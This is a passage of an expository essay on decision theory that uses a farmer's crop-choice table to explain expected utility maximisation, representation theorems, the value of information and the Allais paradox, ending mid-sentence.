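# Linking beliefs, preferences and actions: expected utility maximisation and its alternatives

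## Beliefs, preferences, actions and the rule that joins them

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their actions will lead to. Lara Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces its first formal version to letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all use the theory now, and most of them start from the principle that an agent should maximise expected utility. Roughly, this means choosing the act whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by their probability. The principle is one answer to the broader question of how an agent's beliefs and preferences together determine what it should do.

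We cannot predict what a farmer will sow from her beliefs alone or from her preferences alone. Suppose she has to sow before she knows the season's weather, but is almost certain that the year will be wet and knows that rice does best in wet years. She may want the most valuable harvest, or she may hate working in flooded fields and gladly earn less to avoid it. Now suppose we know only that she wants the most valuable harvest. Which crop will give her that depends on the weather, and she will not sow rice if she expects a drought.

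Beliefs and preferences determine an action only when a rule connects them. Two farmers could hold the same view of the weather and value every harvest alike, yet one might sow a crop that cannot fail while the other sows one that could pay off hugely. Whether both could be rational is among the main disputes in the field. In *Decisions, Actions, and Games, a Logical Perspective*, the logician Johan van Benthem (2008) writes out the simplest case as a "practical syllogism": the agent can do either of two things, the agent prefers the result of the second, and therefore the agent will, or perhaps should, do the second. He does not choose between "will" and "should". Neither conclusion follows by logic alone, so the syllogism is better read as a description of one kind of agent. A character in van Benthem and van Eijck's dialogue *Game Theory, Logic and Rational Choice* remarks that nothing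 in logic compels people to do what is best for them, and that much great literature is about people who do not.

### Bridge laws

The name "bridge law" for such a rule comes from van Benthem's *Exploring a Theory of Play* (2011). On his account, rationality connects what we can observe with properties that we only postulate, much as Newton's laws do in mechanics. His *Logic in a Social Setting* (2011) explains the comparison using the equation F = ma. We can observe a body's acceleration directly, but its mass and the force on it only indirectly. Once physicists attribute force and mass to bodies, one equation covers a great many motions. Similarly, we see only what people do, but we attribute beliefs and preferences to them. The principle that people choose what they believe to be best for them links these to their behaviour.

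This kind of explanation may seem too easy, since somebody could invent a motive to fit any act, just as somebody could invent a force to fit any motion. Van Benthem replies in a footnote that a force function is more than an ad hoc device because it still makes sense when the physical situation changes, as when objects come or go. The same test applies to the farmer. If we explain this spring's barley by saying that she fears drought, the explanation is useful only if the same fear also fits what she does when the price of rice doubles or a neighbour offers to share the risk. We explain nothing if we have to invent a new fear for every season. Van Benthem calls understanding such uniformities a major challenge, and does not claim to have met it.

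The analogy with Newton's law is limited in two ways. Unlike a stone, which cannot violate F = ma, a farmer can know which crop is best for her and still sow another. A bridge law for agents can therefore serve as advice, which Newton's law cannot. Newton also had a single equation, whereas several rules could serve as the bridge law for agents. Van Benthem holds that "best action" has no unique definition, since in a game so much depends on what sort of agents are playing.

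In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Buchak calls much the same rule an "aggregation norm". She divides expected utility theory into a function that measures how good outcomes are, a function that measures how probable events are, and the norm that combines the two into a value for each act. Rivals to the theory reject at least one of these components. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), Richard Pettigrew defends the orthodox theory against an alternative of Buchak's that allows for caution about risk. They disagree about which rule is right but agree that there has to be one. Unlike van Benthem's rule, theirs yield only preferences among acts. Getting from a preference to the act itself requires the further assumption that people do what they prefer.

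### Advising, predicting, interpreting

Buchak distinguishes three purposes for which people want a bridge law. The normative purpose is advice. The farmer may consult the rule herself, or her bank may use it to judge whether she is running the farm sensibly. The bank's task is harder in one respect, because it must first find out what she wants.

The descriptive use of the rule is to predict what people will choose, whether or not they choose wisely. If farmers reliably overreact to last year's drought, a merchant deciding how much rice seed to stock builds that overreaction into the forecast. Psychologists and economists who study actual choices have found that people depart from expected utility in regular patterns, so they have largely given it up as a description and looked for other formulas.

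Interpretation works in the opposite direction, inferring beliefs and preferences from actions. A neighbour sees barley in the field and works out what the farmer must expect and want, assuming that she is more or less rational. This assumption allows for occasional lapses. Buchak imagines somebody who usually takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least one half, but once leaves it at home though rain is almost certain. We take her usual conduct as the guide to her attitudes and put the exception down to carelessness, rather than concluding that she wanted to get wet that day. The neighbour also faces a problem that the merchant can ignore, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same act. Planting barley may show that the farmer expects drought, or that she expects ordinary weather and dreads a bad year.

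Evidence against a rule in one use therefore need not count against it in another. Experiments in which people violate expected utility count against using it to predict choices, but they leave open whether those people chose well. Still, the uses are not wholly independent. On Buchak's view, to act at all is to aim at taking suitable means to one's ends, so an interpreter with the wrong account of suitable means will attribute the wrong beliefs and desires.

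### States, acts and outcomes

To compare rules exactly, we need a standard way of writing down a decision. The usual one comes from *Foundations of Statistics* by the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), first published in 1954. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An *outcome* (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to each state.

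In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl to make an omelet and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, but ruins the five good eggs and leaves no omelet if it is rotten. Using the saucer guarantees an omelet of five or six eggs but leaves a saucer to wash. If two acts had the same outcomes in every state, Savage would count them as one act.

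Savage's scheme can accommodate more complicated decisions. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage splits each state in two, according to the answer. If a ruined omelet would lead to a further decision about breakfast, he includes that decision in the act, which becomes "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". At the limit, a person would choose a plan for their entire life all at once, which Savage calls "utterly ridiculous". In practice people isolate a small world and decide within it, but he admits that he cannot state criteria for selecting one. Any bridge law has the same weakness, since even a flawless rule will lead to poor choices if the states leave out something that matters.

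An agent's beliefs are represented by *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. If two events cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other will happen is the sum of their separate credences. *Utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, which need not match the money or grain it brings in. *Preference* is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats it as a comparative attitude, in which the agent takes one option to be more desirable or more worthy of choice than another. Savage wanted a definition that an observer could test. Roughly, on his definition, a person prefers one act to another if she would choose it when she had to take one of the two. She is indifferent if adding any small bonus to either act would make her choose that act.

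The choice between these accounts affects what a bridge law has to connect. If preferring rice simply is being disposed to sow it, the law only has to connect credences and utilities to a preference among acts. If preference is an attitude, the law must also connect preference to action, because the farmer can prefer rice and still sow barley, out of habit or weakness of will. Buchak reports that most philosophers now think preference and choice are less closely tied than the behaviourists supposed.

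### The crop table

The farmer's small world has three kinds of weather, and she can plant barley, a mixture of crops, or rice. The entries are her utilities, and her credence in each kind of weather is at the top of its column.

| | Dry (0.3) | Normal (0.4) | Wet (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mixed | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Rice | 0 | 55 | 100 |

The least controversial way to choose from such a table is by *dominance*. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* adds a pizzeria, which may or may not be open, to Savage's egg example. If the egg is rotten and the pizzeria is open, breaking the egg into the bowl and ordering pizza scores 2, while using the bowl without ordering scores −2. The two plans score the same in every other state, so for a cook who uses the bowl, planning to order dominates not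 ordering. Buchak says that a person who violates dominance has failed to connect her preferences about means with her preferences about ends.

Dominance does not help the farmer, because no crop dominates any other. Barley beats both of the others in a dry year but loses to both in a normal one. The mixture beats rice by 20 in a dry year and by 5 in a normal one, but loses to it by 30 in a wet one.

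Dominance does not depend on how probable the states are, but *stochastic dominance* takes the credences into account. One act stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Suppose the farmer could also sow sorghum, worth 70 in a dry year, 60 in a normal one and 25 in a wet one. Sorghum does not dominate the mixture, since it does far worse in wet weather. But dry and wet years are equally probable, so sorghum offers the same 0.3 chance of 70 and 0.4 chance of 60 as the mixture. The remaining 0.3 chance is of 25 with sorghum and 20 with the mixture. If she cares only about how good the outcome is, and not which weather it comes with, she has every reason to choose sorghum.

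For the three crops she actually has, the chances of reaching each level are as follows.

| Chance of at least | 20 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Barley is ahead of both rivals at 40 and behind both at 55. The mixture is ahead of rice at 20 and 60, and behind it at 100. Again, no option dominates another. Both tests use only the order of the utilities, not the sizes of the differences between them, so neither can determine whether the 30 that rice gains over the mixture in a wet year makes up for the 20 it loses in a dry one. The farmer needs a rule that weighs gains against losses, and any such rule will be more open to dispute than dominance is.

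### What a stronger rule has to settle

Three simple rules lead her to choose three different crops, even when her beliefs and preferences stay the same. If she looks only at the worst each crop can do, she sows barley. If she looks only at the best, she sows rice. If she plans only for the most likely weather, she sows the mixture, which beats rice by 60 to 55 in a normal year. Each rule leaves most of the table unused. Van Benthem describes the first two as the ways a pessimist and an optimist compare sets of outcomes, and thinks there is no single recipe that rational agents must follow. Expected utility has the advantage of using every number in the table, but it also fixes how much each one counts. An outcome with a probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.3, whether it is the worst the crop can bring or the best. People who care about security may want the bad outcomes to count for more.

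The rule assumes exact credences and complete preferences, but a real farmer may have neither. She may be able to say only that the chance of a wet year is between 0.2 and 0.4, or that normal weather is more plausible than either extreme. She may also neither prefer one of two harvests nor be indifferent between them, for example when one pays well and the other keeps the soil healthy. The rule then gives her no guidance until somebody extends it or she makes up the missing numbers.

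The table treats the weather as independent of what she sows. Dominance relies on this too, since comparing crops state by state makes sense only if the weather would be the same whichever crop she sowed. But suppose damp spring air makes her joints ache, the ache makes her want to plant rice, and damp springs tend to come before wet summers. Sowing rice would then be a sign of a wet year without causing one. A rule also has to determine whether she should count that in favour of rice.

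It is also an open question whether belief and preference are the right ingredients, or the only ones. Some philosophers suspect that a desire is a belief about what is good, which would leave the bridge law with only one kind of attitude. Others want to add a third kind, intention. Last autumn the farmer may have resolved to grow rice and dug ditches for it. The ditches change what each crop will yield, so their effect can be included in the table, but there is no row or column for the resolution itself. Van Benthem observes that in a game, a player's beliefs about the other side's moves are expectations, while her beliefs about her own next move are "more like intentions", and a table of weather and harvests has no place for these.

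## How expected utility maximisation works

To state the rule exactly, write P(s) for the farmer's credence in a state s, and u(A, s) for the utility of what the act A leads to in that state. The expected utility of A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × u(A, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. The rule is to choose an act for which this number is highest. For the three crops it comes to:

- Barley: 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 = 40
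- Mixed: 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 51
- Rice: 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 55 + 0.3 × 100 = 52

So the farmer should sow rice, but its expected utility is only 1 higher than the mixture's. Weighted by probability, rice loses 6 to the mixture in dry years and 2 in normal years, and gains 9 in wet years. If she moved 0.02 of her credence from wet to dry, rice and the mixture would both have an expected utility of 50.

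The formula adds a separate term for each state, so a crop's yield in one kind of weather contributes the same amount whatever it yields in the others. If two crops did equally well in normal years, she could ignore the middle column when comparing them. Most of the axioms below, and most of the objections to them, concern this feature.

### Measuring utility with lotteries

The utilities have to do more than rank the harvests. Suppose we replace every entry in the crop table with ten times its square root. The seven different harvests stay in the same order, from 0 to 100, but barley now scores 63.2, the mixture 69.5 and rice 59.7. Rice has dropped from first place to last. The rule's results therefore depend on the size of the gaps in utility between harvests, and we need some way of measuring them.

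The method goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and to the 1944 book on games by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The best harvest in the table (rice in a wet year) gets the value 100 and the worst (rice in a dry year) gets 0. To place the mixed harvest of a normal year on this scale, we offer the farmer a choice between that harvest for certain and a lottery that yields the best harvest with probability p and the worst otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is 0.9 and the certain harvest when p is 0.3, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.6, the utility of the mixed harvest is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

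We could have chosen numbers other than 0 and 100. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok is worth 0.75. If Amsterdam is worth 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok is worth 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. In general, we can multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant without changing how the options rank. This is what decision theorists mean by calling utility unique "up to positive linear transformation".

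Utilities of 100 and 40 therefore do not make the best harvest two and a half times as good as barley. We can say that the step from the worst harvest to barley is twice as large as the step from barley to the mixed harvest of a normal year, since ratios of differences are the same on every permitted scale. We also cannot compare two people's utilities. Two travellers may give identical answers about every lottery even though one longs to visit Cardiff and the other finds it only the least dull of the three places.

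### Caution about money

People who maximise expected utility need not maximise expected money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the richer he is. In his example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, a lottery ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. It can be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket but not for a pauper, although it pays 10,000 on average.

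A utility function that flattens out as money increases expresses this kind of caution. Suppose a neighbour faces the same table as the farmer, but the entries are his profits in thousands of dollars, and his utility is ten times the square root of the entry. The first $10,000 of profit adds about 32 to his utility, while going from $90,000 to $100,000 adds about 5. His expected utilities are the ones we got by taking square roots: 69.5 for the mixture, 63.2 for barley and 59.7 for rice. He likes rice least, even though it has the highest average profit, $52,000. He would be equally happy with a certain profit of about $35,600 as with planting rice.

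The farmer's entries are utilities, so they already include any dread she has of a lean year. If she lowered rice's score again because it is risky, she would no longer be following the rule.

### The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

So far we have assumed that the farmer judges lotteries by their expected utility, and used this to work out her utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from four axioms about her preferences. Their result is a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity.

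*Completeness* requires that, of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A. If her preferences satisfy both, she can rank all the lotteries in a single order, with ties allowed. The usual defence of Transitivity is that violating it exposes an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together leave her worse off by her own standards. Suppose the farmer thinks a mixed field is at least as good as a barley field, and a rice field at least as good as a mixed one, but prefers barley to rice. She is willing to swap barley for the mixture, swap the mixture for rice, and then pay to get the barley back, which leaves her with the field she began with and less money.

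*Continuity* requires that if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. This guarantees that the lottery method will find a number for every harvest. It also means that however terrible an outcome is, she would accept a small enough chance of it for a modest gain. Many people think they would never risk death for $10, but as the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* observes, the same people cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped.

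*Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that hail will flatten whatever she has planted. If she would prefer rice to the mixture without the risk of hail, she should still prefer it with that risk, because her choice matters only if the hail does not come, and in that case she prefers rice. Independence makes the formula a plain sum. It is also the axiom that people most famously violate, in choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

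The proof is short in outline. We also need to assume that she treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to a simple lottery with the same overall chances. Then:

1. Take the best and worst outcomes, and consider lotteries that have only these two as prizes. By Independence, she prefers whichever gives the higher chance of the best.
2. By Continuity, each outcome is exactly as good to her as one of these best-or-worst lotteries. Call the chance of the best outcome in that lottery the utility of the outcome.
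3. By Independence, we can replace every prize in any lottery with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery, and she will be indifferent to the change.
4. The result has only two final prizes. Its overall chance of the best one is the sum of the original probabilities, each multiplied by the utility of its prize. That sum is the expected utility.
5. By step 1 she prefers the lottery for which this sum is higher. Completeness and Transitivity ensure that the comparisons cover every pair and fit together.

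If the weather is treated as a lottery, the proof gives the crops' scores a concrete meaning. The mixture is as good to the farmer as a 0.51 chance of the best harvest and a 0.49 chance of the worst, while rice is as good as a 0.52 chance of the best and a 0.48 chance of the worst. Anyone who accepts the axioms and the farmer's earlier answers about single harvests can hardly reject the conclusion that rice is the better choice, because choosing the mixture would mean choosing a smaller chance of the better prize.

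### Getting credences as well

The weather does not come with known chances as a lottery does, so a theory of the farmer's choices has to infer both her credences and her utilities from her preferences. The two are as hard to separate as they were for the neighbour who saw barley in her field.

Ramsey's solution, as *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes it, starts from "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth makes no difference in itself to how much a person values anything else. An example is that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that pays the better of two prizes on heads and the worse on tails, and the same bet with the prizes swapped. Then her credence in heads must be one half. Ramsey can use bets on this coin to find the outcome she values midway between two others, then the midpoints of those intervals, and so on until he has a whole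 scale. He can then use the scale to measure her other credences. If she is indifferent between a prize worth 30 for certain and a bet that pays a prize worth 100 in a wet year and one worth 0 otherwise, her credence in a wet year is 0.3.

Ramsey left only a sketch of his proof. Savage's 1954 theorem became the standard one, and it derives beliefs before utilities, the reverse of Ramsey's order. On Savage's definition, the farmer thinks a wet year more likely than a dry one if she would rather stake a prize on wet than on dry. Several axioms make this definition workable. Her preferences among acts must be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. This is the *Sure-Thing Principle*, which plays the same role as Independence. How she ranks outcomes must not depend on which state they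 occur in. Her choice of which event to bet on must not change with the size of the prize. Finally, she must prefer at least one act to another.

These axioms order events by likelihood, and one more axiom turns this ordering into numerical probabilities. It requires that the farmer can always divide the states more finely, for instance by the results of repeated coin tosses. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. If she would rather bet on a wet year than on any 307 of these outcomes, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on a wet year, her credence in a wet year lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses narrow this range. Savage proves that exactly one probability function fits the ordering, then uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to derive utilities, which are again unique up to scale and zero point.

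This result needs strong assumptions. Savage requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including those nobody could carry out. The crop table has seven different outcomes and three states, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 acts to rank, of which the farmer can perform three. The other 340 include impossible acts, such as one that gives her a wet year's rice harvest in a drought.

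Savage also needs outcomes to be equally good in every state, and the two requirements are hard to satisfy together. A full barn is worth more to the farmer in a dry year, when her neighbours' crops have failed and prices are high. To keep the outcome's value constant, we must describe it more fully, as "a full barn in a drought". But then the acts she must rank include one that gives her a full barn in a drought when the year is wet. The more fully we describe the outcomes she cares about, the more of Savage's acts contradict themselves in this way. His defenders can reply that she needs to rank such acts only hypothetically, but it is hard to see what she would be comparing.

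### Jeffrey's version

Like dominance, the Sure-Thing Principle is plausible only if the states do not depend on the act. Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit, and the states are the possible lengths of her life. Smoking looks better in every state, because however long she lives, she would rather have smoked. But this comparison ignores the effect of smoking on how long she lives. Savage would have her use different states, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke. To choose them, however, she must already know which states are independent of her acts, which is a fact about the beliefs his theorem was meant to reveal.

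Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 does without the division into acts, states and outcomes. Credences and desirabilities both attach to propositions, and an act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. If a proposition p can be true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on, its desirability is

Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) × Des(pᵢ),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p. "I sow rice" can be true in a dry, a normal or a wet year. If sowing rice is no evidence about the weather, its desirability is 52, as before. If it is, the weights change, and Jeffrey and Savage can then disagree about what to do, most notoriously in Newcomb's problem.

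Jeffrey's theory needs no impossible acts, since its agent ranks only propositions she thinks could be true. He replaces the Sure-Thing Principle with an axiom called Averaging: if p and q cannot both be true, then "p or q" is never better than both or worse than both. A second axiom, Impartiality, ensures that her preferences give a consistent test of whether two propositions are equally probable. It is less intuitive than Averaging, and Jeffrey conceded that "the axiom is there because we need it".

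Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory, which determines probabilities and desirabilities less uniquely than Savage's theorem determines probabilities and utilities. Suppose the farmer has already sown rice, so only the weather is uncertain, and we set the zero of desirability at her present expectation of 52. The table shows two ways of describing her.

| | Dry | Normal | Wet |
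|---|---|---|---|
| Credence, first description | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Desirability, first description | −52 | 3 | 48 |
| Credence, second description | 0.144 | 0.412 | 0.444 |
| Desirability, second description | −108.3 | 2.9 | 32.4 |

She has the same preferences among all the propositions we can build from these three under both descriptions. For example, in both she slightly prefers no news to "dry or wet". But in the first she thinks a normal year is more likely than a wet one, and in the second she thinks a wet year is more likely, so we can't tell from her preferences alone which description is right.

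Economists who think that only choices can reveal beliefs find this unacceptable, which may be why they have mostly ignored Jeffrey. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right on this point, because we should not expect reasonable conditions on preference to determine a person's beliefs completely. Joyce shows that we can recover unique credences by adding a separate "more likely than" relation with its own axioms. This approach seems more natural to me, though it means giving up on deriving belief from preference.

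### What a forecast is worth

Looking for more information is itself an act, and the same rule covers it. Suppose that before sowing, the farmer could get a forecast that is never wrong. If it was for a dry year she would sow barley and get 40, for a normal year the mixture and 60, and for a wet year rice and 100. She does not yet know which forecast she will get, but her credences in the three are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. So the expected utility of hearing the forecast and then choosing is

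0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 66.

Without the forecast, her highest possible expected utility is 52. The forecast raises that by 14, so she should buy it if paying for it would lower her utility by less than 14. Part of the gain comes from barley, which has the lowest expected utility of the three crops without the forecast but is the best choice if she knows a drought is coming.

A less informative forecast is worth less, but if it is free, its value cannot be negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the proof step by step. Suppose the forecast reveals only whether the year will be dry. We can divide each crop's expected utility into the part from dry years and the part from all other years.

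| | Forecast "dry" | Forecast "not dry" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Mixed | 6 | 45 | 51 |
| Rice | 0 | 52 | 52 |

If she has to choose without the forecast, she must take a whole row, and the best row adds up to 52. With the forecast, she can take the best entry in each column, which gives 12 + 52 = 64. Good proved that in any table, the sum of the highest entries in the columns is at least as great as the sum of any single row, and is greater unless one act is best in every column. A forecast therefore has value only if it might change what she does.

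Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If a probability is simply a relation between a hypothesis and some body of evidence, then the probability that a horse will win, given who is riding it, is just as correct as its probability given everything we know about the race. Ayer's puzzle was why we should bet using the second probability. Good's answer is that we can expect to do better that way. He treats even the evidence we already have as a record that we can choose whether to consult, and consulting it is worthwhile whenever it costs nothing. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. Ramsey had also proved the result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that Brian Skyrms found among Ramsey's papers in 1986.

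The argument assumes that the farmer will revise her credences by conditionalisation, replacing her credence in each hypothesis with her earlier credence in it given what she has learned. It also assumes that she will then choose the best act, and that getting the information does not change what the acts would lead to. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* is about how the result fails without assumptions of this kind. For example, if the farmer's landlord raises the rent of any tenant who consults a forecaster, the forecast is not free in the required sense, even if the forecaster charges nothing. The result also depends on precise credences and utilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* proves that it does not extend to agents who lack them, at least on the plausible rules now available.

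### The long run

The weighted average may not match any harvest the farmer will ever bring in. One old argument for why she should still care about it appeals to the laws of large numbers. If she repeats a gamble many times and the results do not affect one another, her average gain per trial will very probably be close to the gamble's expected value.

The number of repetitions needed depends on the payoffs and their probabilities, and for the crops in the table it is large. Rice beats the mixture by 1 on average, but in a single year the difference between them is typically about 20 either way. After forty seasons, a working lifetime, the chance that rice is ahead in total is only about six in ten. She would need more than a thousand seasons to be 95 per cent sure that it would be. The argument therefore gives her little reason to prefer rice to the mixture, although the advantage of rice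 over barley is larger and would show much sooner.

People make many important decisions, such as choosing a career or a spouse, only once or a few times, and the options are different each time. When choices do recur, their results are often connected. If one course of antibiotics fails to cure a patient, the next is less likely to work, because resistant bacteria may have spread. A farmer whose rice fails in the first year may lose the farm, and with it the remaining thirty-nine seasons. The argument also adds up the utilities of separate years, which assumes that a good harvest is worth as much after nine good harvests as after nine failures.

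Even with endless independent repetitions, the laws of large numbers imply only that the average will very probably be close to the expected value, so unending bad luck remains possible. To count that high probability as a reason for choosing rice, the farmer must already accept that probabilities should guide her choices, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. The argument gives an insurer or a casino a good reason to care about averages, but we need another argument for a single choice.

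### What the axioms can justify

The other main argument uses the representation theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Lyle Zynda, sets it out with three premises. The first is that the axioms are requirements of rationality. The second is that anyone who satisfies them can be represented as having probabilistic credences and preferring acts with higher expected utility. The third is that anyone who can be represented this way really has those credences and preferences. The conclusion is that a person who does not prefer acts with higher expected utility is irrational.

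Only the second premise is mathematical. The third raises the separate question of whether the numbers describe anything in the person's mind. The first matters for advice, and no theorem can establish it. Someone who finds the axioms obvious can conclude from the proof that she should maximise expected utility, while someone who is sure that it is reasonable to take the safe crop here can accept the same proof and conclude that one of the axioms is not a requirement of reason.

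No single choice violates the axioms by itself. If we know only that the farmer sows barley, we can always find credences and utilities that make barley the best crop. She violates an axiom only if her choice conflicts with her other preferences, such as her answers about lotteries, and the theorem doesn't settle which of them she should give up. She may also be able to remove the conflict by describing the outcomes more finely, for example by distinguishing a failed crop from a failed crop that she could have avoided. If we allow every such description, nobody ever violates the axioms and the theory rules nothing out. To prevent this, we need a view about which differences between outcomes a person may reasonably care about, which the axioms don't provide.

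Some of the axioms are not plausible requirements of rationality. A person can reasonably have no preferences about 340 impossible plantings. Savage's proof requires these preferences, so its conclusion does not apply to someone who lacks them.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) go further in *Rationality of Belief*, arguing that satisfying Savage's axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for rational beliefs. To show that it is not sufficient, they describe a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. He gave no probability to being less than brilliant, so when he fails his exams and updates correctly, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him. He is deluded, though he may satisfy every axiom. A defender of Savage can accept this, because the axioms test whether beliefs and preferences fit together, and we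 can add a separate requirement that beliefs fit the evidence.

The argument against necessity is harder to answer, because it makes those two requirements conflict. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), the same economists imagine a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. To satisfy the axioms, the official has to act as if she had a definite probability for each outcome. But she would have to make the numbers up, and she could hardly defend her decision to bereaved parents by citing them. Gilboa and his co-authors think it more rational for her to admit that she does not know the probabilities.

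Their main target is Completeness. They point out that the other central axioms can give a person reasons for a preference. If she has grounds for preferring rice to the mixture and the mixture to barley, Transitivity gives her grounds for preferring rice to barley. Completeness only requires her to have a preference and doesn't help her find one. The usual defence is that she has to choose something, so her choice will reveal a preference. That works if we define preference by choice, as Savage did, but it doesn't show that she has made a judgment based on reasons.

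They are also unconvinced by money pumps, because an agent who can foresee the whole series of trades misdescribes her options if she treats each trade as final, and a real person would notice what was happening well before she was ruined. This is a fair objection to the story of the ruined trader, but it weakens the argument less as a test of consistency. The farmer who pays to return to the field she started with has acted on each of her preferences in turn, and it is reasonable to ask whether she would still endorse them all once she saw where they lead.

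Gilboa and colleagues suggest that the official deciding about the vaccine might keep to the established practice unless she has good reason to change it, or choose the option whose worst case is least bad. They admit that neither approach is perfectly rational, since the first favours the status quo and the second violates the Sure-Thing Principle. In their view, there may be no perfectly rational choice in such a case, only a compromise between having coherent preferences and having beliefs one can justify. If the farmer's 0.3 for a wet year rests on long weather records, she can have both. If she picked it because the formula needed a number, her preference for rice over the mixture depends on a figure she had no more reason to choose than 0.28.

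## Giving outcomes a weight other than their probability

A farmer whose credences are based on long weather records may still object to weighting each possible harvest by exactly its probability. In 1953 Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people seem to use weights other than the probabilities. This pair has been the main test case for alternatives to expected utility maximisation ever since.

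### Allais's two choices

In the first choice, a person can have $1 million for certain, or take a gamble with a 0.10 chance of $5 million, a 0.89 chance of $1 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. In the second, she can have a 0.11 chance of $1 million or a 0.10 chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

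No utility function fits both answers. Set the utility of nothing at 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the two prizes. If she prefers the sure million, then

u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5), and so 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5).

If she prefers the chance of $5 million in the second choice, then 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1), which is the opposite of what her first choice implies. Ordinary caution about money cannot explain her answers, because the contradiction arises however quickly her utility function flattens out.

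To see which axiom she violates, let a draw from 100 numbered tickets settle every lottery.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First choice: gamble | 0 | $5m | $1m |
| Second choice: smaller prize | $1m | $1m | 0 |
| Second choice: larger prize | 0 | $5m | 0 |

Within each choice, the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so the Sure-Thing Principle requires her to ignore those tickets. The two choices offer the same options on tickets 1 to 11, so she should gamble in both or in neither.

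Her answers are still easy to defend. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) argues that the sure million has a much higher minimum than the alternative gamble, and that this outweighs everything else. In the second choice, both gambles could leave her with nothing, so she might as well try for the larger prize at almost the same odds.

### How often people choose this way

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included a version of the problem in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. Participants imagined choosing between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 0.33 chance of 2,500, a 0.66 chance of 2,400 and a 0.01 chance of nothing. They then chose between a 0.34 chance of 2,400 and a 0.33 chance of 2,500. About 59 per cent of the 75 participants gave Allais's pair of answers. This figure comes from a reconstruction, which is approximate because the published frequencies do not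 quite add up.

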